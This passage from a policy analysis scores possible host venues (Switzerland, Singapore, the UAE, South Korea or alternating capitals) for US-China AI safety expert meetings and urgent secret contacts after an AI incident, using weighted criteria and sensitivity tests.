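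Singapore would be particularly useful to technical experts. It has a government AI safety institute and is starting a scheme to accredit independent testers of AI systems. It is spending more than S$1 billion on public AI research between 2025 and 2030, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *Singapore Allocates SGD 1 Billion to Strengthen AI Research Ecosystem* (2026). But its commercial partners are mostly American. *Singapore deepens AI ecosystem with global collaborators to accelerate real-world deployment* (2026), from IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator, announced collaborations with OpenAI, Nvidia and Google. Chinese delegates might therefore prefer to meet in a government building rather than a company's laboratory.

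Singapore will chair ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc, in 2027, according to Iau's *Singapore eyes Asean connectivity amid new US-China dynamic*. The chairmanship will give American and Chinese officials ordinary reasons to visit.

The UAE is the stronger of the two Gulf candidates on AI, but it is closer to Washington than its trade with China might suggest. American forces use Al Dhafra air base near Abu Dhabi. The leading Emirati AI company, G42, agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested in it in 2024. G42 was also in the UAE's delegation to the June 2026 Pax Silica summit, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*. Washington later relaxed its chip restrictions on the UAE after Emirati support in the conflict with Iran, according to a headline in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish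 World AI Cooperation Organization*. The UAE may not look even-handed to Beijing so soon after that favour.

As of January 2026, Saudi Arabia had not joined Pax Silica but had negotiated its own large AI deal with the United States, according to Gulf News' *Major move*. Dawn lists both Gulf states among the founding members of President Trump's Board of Peace. A new crisis over the Strait of Hormuz could close the airspace around either state at short notice.

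South Korea has a mutual defence treaty with the United States and hosts about 28,500 American troops. A Singapore-based academic told Fortune (2025) that Washington included the country in Pax Silica from the start because it is central to advanced chip manufacturing. South Korea's memory chip makers, Samsung and SK Hynix, run large plants in China, and these plants need American permission to import some equipment. Both the United States and China can therefore put pressure on Seoul. South Korea has had a government AI safety institute since 2024.

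Malaysia would be a less aligned host, but it has less technical expertise. It is a founding member of WAICO, according to The Asset, and it signed a trade agreement with the United States in October 2025, according to the Asia Society. Its chip industry mainly does packaging and testing, which the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* places at the end of the supply chain. That work gives Malaysia little expertise in how advanced AI models fail.

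If the two countries took turns hosting, experts would meet in Washington and then in Beijing, with the host's agencies and AI companies close at hand. Visits have been easy to arrange in 2026 because the presidents were travelling too. The APEC and G20 summits of 2027 are in third countries, so the AI talks alone would have to justify the trips.

### Five criteria and the scores

Each candidate gets a score from 0 (useless) to 5 (about as good as possible) on five criteria.

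- **Technical help.** Are there engineers, laboratories and agencies nearby that the delegates could call on?
- **Equal standing.** Would both sides see the place as fair? Either can refuse to come, so the score should be the lower of the two that Washington and Beijing would give.
- **Surviving a quarrel.** Would the place still be available if relations soured?
- **Discretion.** Could a small group arrive, meet and leave unnoticed?
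- **Speed.** How soon could people from both capitals be in one room?

Speed is the only criterion scored by a simple rule. A place scores 4 if the longer of the two flights, from Washington or from Beijing, takes less than 12 hours, 3 if it takes 12 to 15, and 2 if it takes more. Geneva is about 11 hours from Beijing. From Washington, Abu Dhabi is about 13 hours away, Seoul and Beijing about 14, and Singapore about 19.

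| | Switzerland | Singapore | UAE | South Korea | Alternation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical help | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Equal standing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 (2 for a single meeting) |
| Surviving a quarrel | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Discretion | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Speed | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Apart from speed, these scores are judgements, and a well-informed reader could change many of them by a point. South Korea scores 2 for discretion because its press is large and competitive, and the UAE scores 4 because its media are tightly controlled. Alternation gets two scores for equal standing because the turns even out over a series of meetings, but one side is the guest at any single meeting.

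South Korea's alliance with the United States lowers its scores for both equal standing and surviving a quarrel, so the method partly counts the alliance twice. Raising its score for surviving a quarrel to 3 would not move South Korea into the top three for either task.

### The expert meeting

The weights add up to 100. For the expert meeting, technical help gets 50 because the delegates have to produce a usable draft. Secrecy and speed hardly matter when both governments have announced the meeting weeks ahead.

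| Criterion | Expert meeting | Urgent secret contact |
|---|---|---|
| Technical help | 50 | 5 |
| Equal standing | 25 | 10 |
| Surviving a quarrel | 15 | 30 |
| Discretion | 5 | 30 |
| Speed | 5 | 25 |

A candidate's total is the weighted sum of its scores divided by 100. For alternation, the weighted sum is (50 × 5) + (25 × 4) + (15 × 1) + (5 × 2) + (5 × 3) = 390, so the total is 3.90 out of 5.

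The next table repeats the calculation with two other sets of weights. In the "worse relations" column, 20 points of weight move from technical help to surviving a quarrel. In the last column, every criterion has a weight of 20.

| Expert meeting | Main weights | Worse relations | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternation | 3.90 | 3.10 | 3.00 |
| Singapore | 3.65 | 3.65 | 3.40 |
| Switzerland | 3.50 | 3.70 | 3.80 |
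| South Korea | 3.05 | 2.65 | 2.60 |
| UAE | 2.80 | 2.80 | 3.00 |

Alternation scores highest with the main weights, but only narrowly. Moving seven points of weight from technical help to surviving a quarrel puts Singapore ahead. The choice therefore depends mostly on whether the organisers expect relations to stay as good as they were in late 2026. Organisers who are unsure could plan to alternate and reserve a fallback in Singapore or Geneva.

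Changing a candidate's score for technical help by one point moves its total by 0.50, which is more than the gap between alternation and Switzerland. The top three are not clearly separated. South Korea and the UAE are far enough behind that changing a single disputed score would not normally put either first.

Alternation's 5 for technical help may also be too high. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the two countries had been trading accusations of AI theft. Companies in either country may refuse to let visitors from the other near their engineers. If neither government could get its companies to take part, the score would fall to 4 and alternation's total to 3.40, below both Singapore and Switzerland.

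### The urgent secret contact

After a serious incident, the delegates would bring the technical evidence with them and need little help from local laboratories. They would need to arrive quickly and unseen, in a place that still welcomed both sides. The second set of weights reflects this. The "speed first" column is for a case in which the damage is still spreading. It raises speed to 50 and lowers discretion to 20 and surviving a quarrel to 15.

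| Urgent secret contact | Main weights | Speed first |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 3.95 | 3.95 |
| Singapore | 3.40 | 2.90 |
| UAE | 3.20 | 3.10 |
| South Korea | 2.35 | 2.60 |
| Alternation | 2.10 | 2.50 |

Alternation drops from first place to last because one government now believes that the other has harmed it, and a senior envoy arriving in its capital would be noticeable and hard to explain. If the visit became politically impossible, alternation would fail the condition that both sides accept the place, and would be ruled out whatever its score. An ambassador already in the capital could still deliver a message within the hour, but probably could not settle a dispute about a model's logs.

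Switzerland's lead here is firmer than the lead that alternating hosts had for the expert meeting. Switzerland stays ahead even when speed makes up half the score, because Geneva is the only candidate that both delegations can reach in less than 12 hours. Singapore is far from Washington, so it falls behind the UAE when speed is given the most weight.

The ranking still depends on the assumption that Geneva is discreet. A few more officials are easy to miss among the city's many diplomats, but it also has many journalists who cover diplomacy. If Switzerland's discretion score were only 2, its total would fall to 3.35, narrowly behind Singapore's. Talks in Geneva would be harder to keep discreet in the weeks around the 2027 AI summit.

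Substituting the other regional candidates changes the top of the rankings little. Malaysia might score 2 for technical help, 3 for equal standing, 4 for surviving a quarrel, 3 for discretion and 2 for speed. Its total would then be 2.60 for the expert meeting, below South Korea's, and 3.00 for the urgent contact, well above South Korea's. Saudi Arabia might score one point higher than the UAE for equal standing and one point lower for technical help, which would give it 3.25 for the urgent contact.

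### Facts that would change the ranking

Some of these scores depend on decisions that governments could make within months.

- Singapore could join WAICO while staying in Pax Silica. If Washington did not object, its score for equal standing would rise to 4, and it would tie with alternation for the expert meeting at 3.90.
- China could forbid its AI engineers to visit the United States. Alternation would then fail the entry condition for an expert meeting, whatever its score.
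- Switzerland could restrict technology exports to China in line with American policy. If its equal standing fell to 2, its total for the expert meeting would drop to 3.00. It would still lead for the urgent contact, with 3.75, provided that Beijing went on accepting it at all.
- A lasting settlement over the Strait of Hormuz would make the UAE more dependable. One more point for surviving a quarrel would lift it to 3.50 for the urgent contact, above Singapore.

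Anyone repeating the exercise should set the weights before looking at the scores, because it is otherwise easy to adjust the weights until a favourite wins. It also helps if one person who knows Washington's concerns and another who knows Beijing's score the candidates separately. If they give a country 5 and 1 for equal standing, the average of 3 would hide the risk that one government will refuse to go there.

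### What to watch in the first year

For the expert meeting, the best early sign is that largely the same engineers return for a second session, which means that visas, legal clearances and employers' permissions all came through. Within a year, the group should also have a draft of the alert criteria, with examples of incidents that do and do not qualify. A host with poor access to specialists will delay that draft.

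If engineers attend the first session and only diplomats attend the next, organisers should treat this as a warning and ask the engineers why they stayed away. Trouble with immunity or travel permission suggests a problem with the venue, but an order from the capital to stop sharing information would have had the same effect at any venue.

Organisers of a secret meeting place should test it before a disaster by holding an unannounced drill within the first six months, in which each government sends a small team to the agreed city. Both teams should be able to reach a secure room and contact their governments within 36 hours, and the press should not report the drill during the following month. If a team gets stuck at the airport or the host's foreign minister turns up to greet it, the two governments should choose another place while relations still allow them to discuss one.
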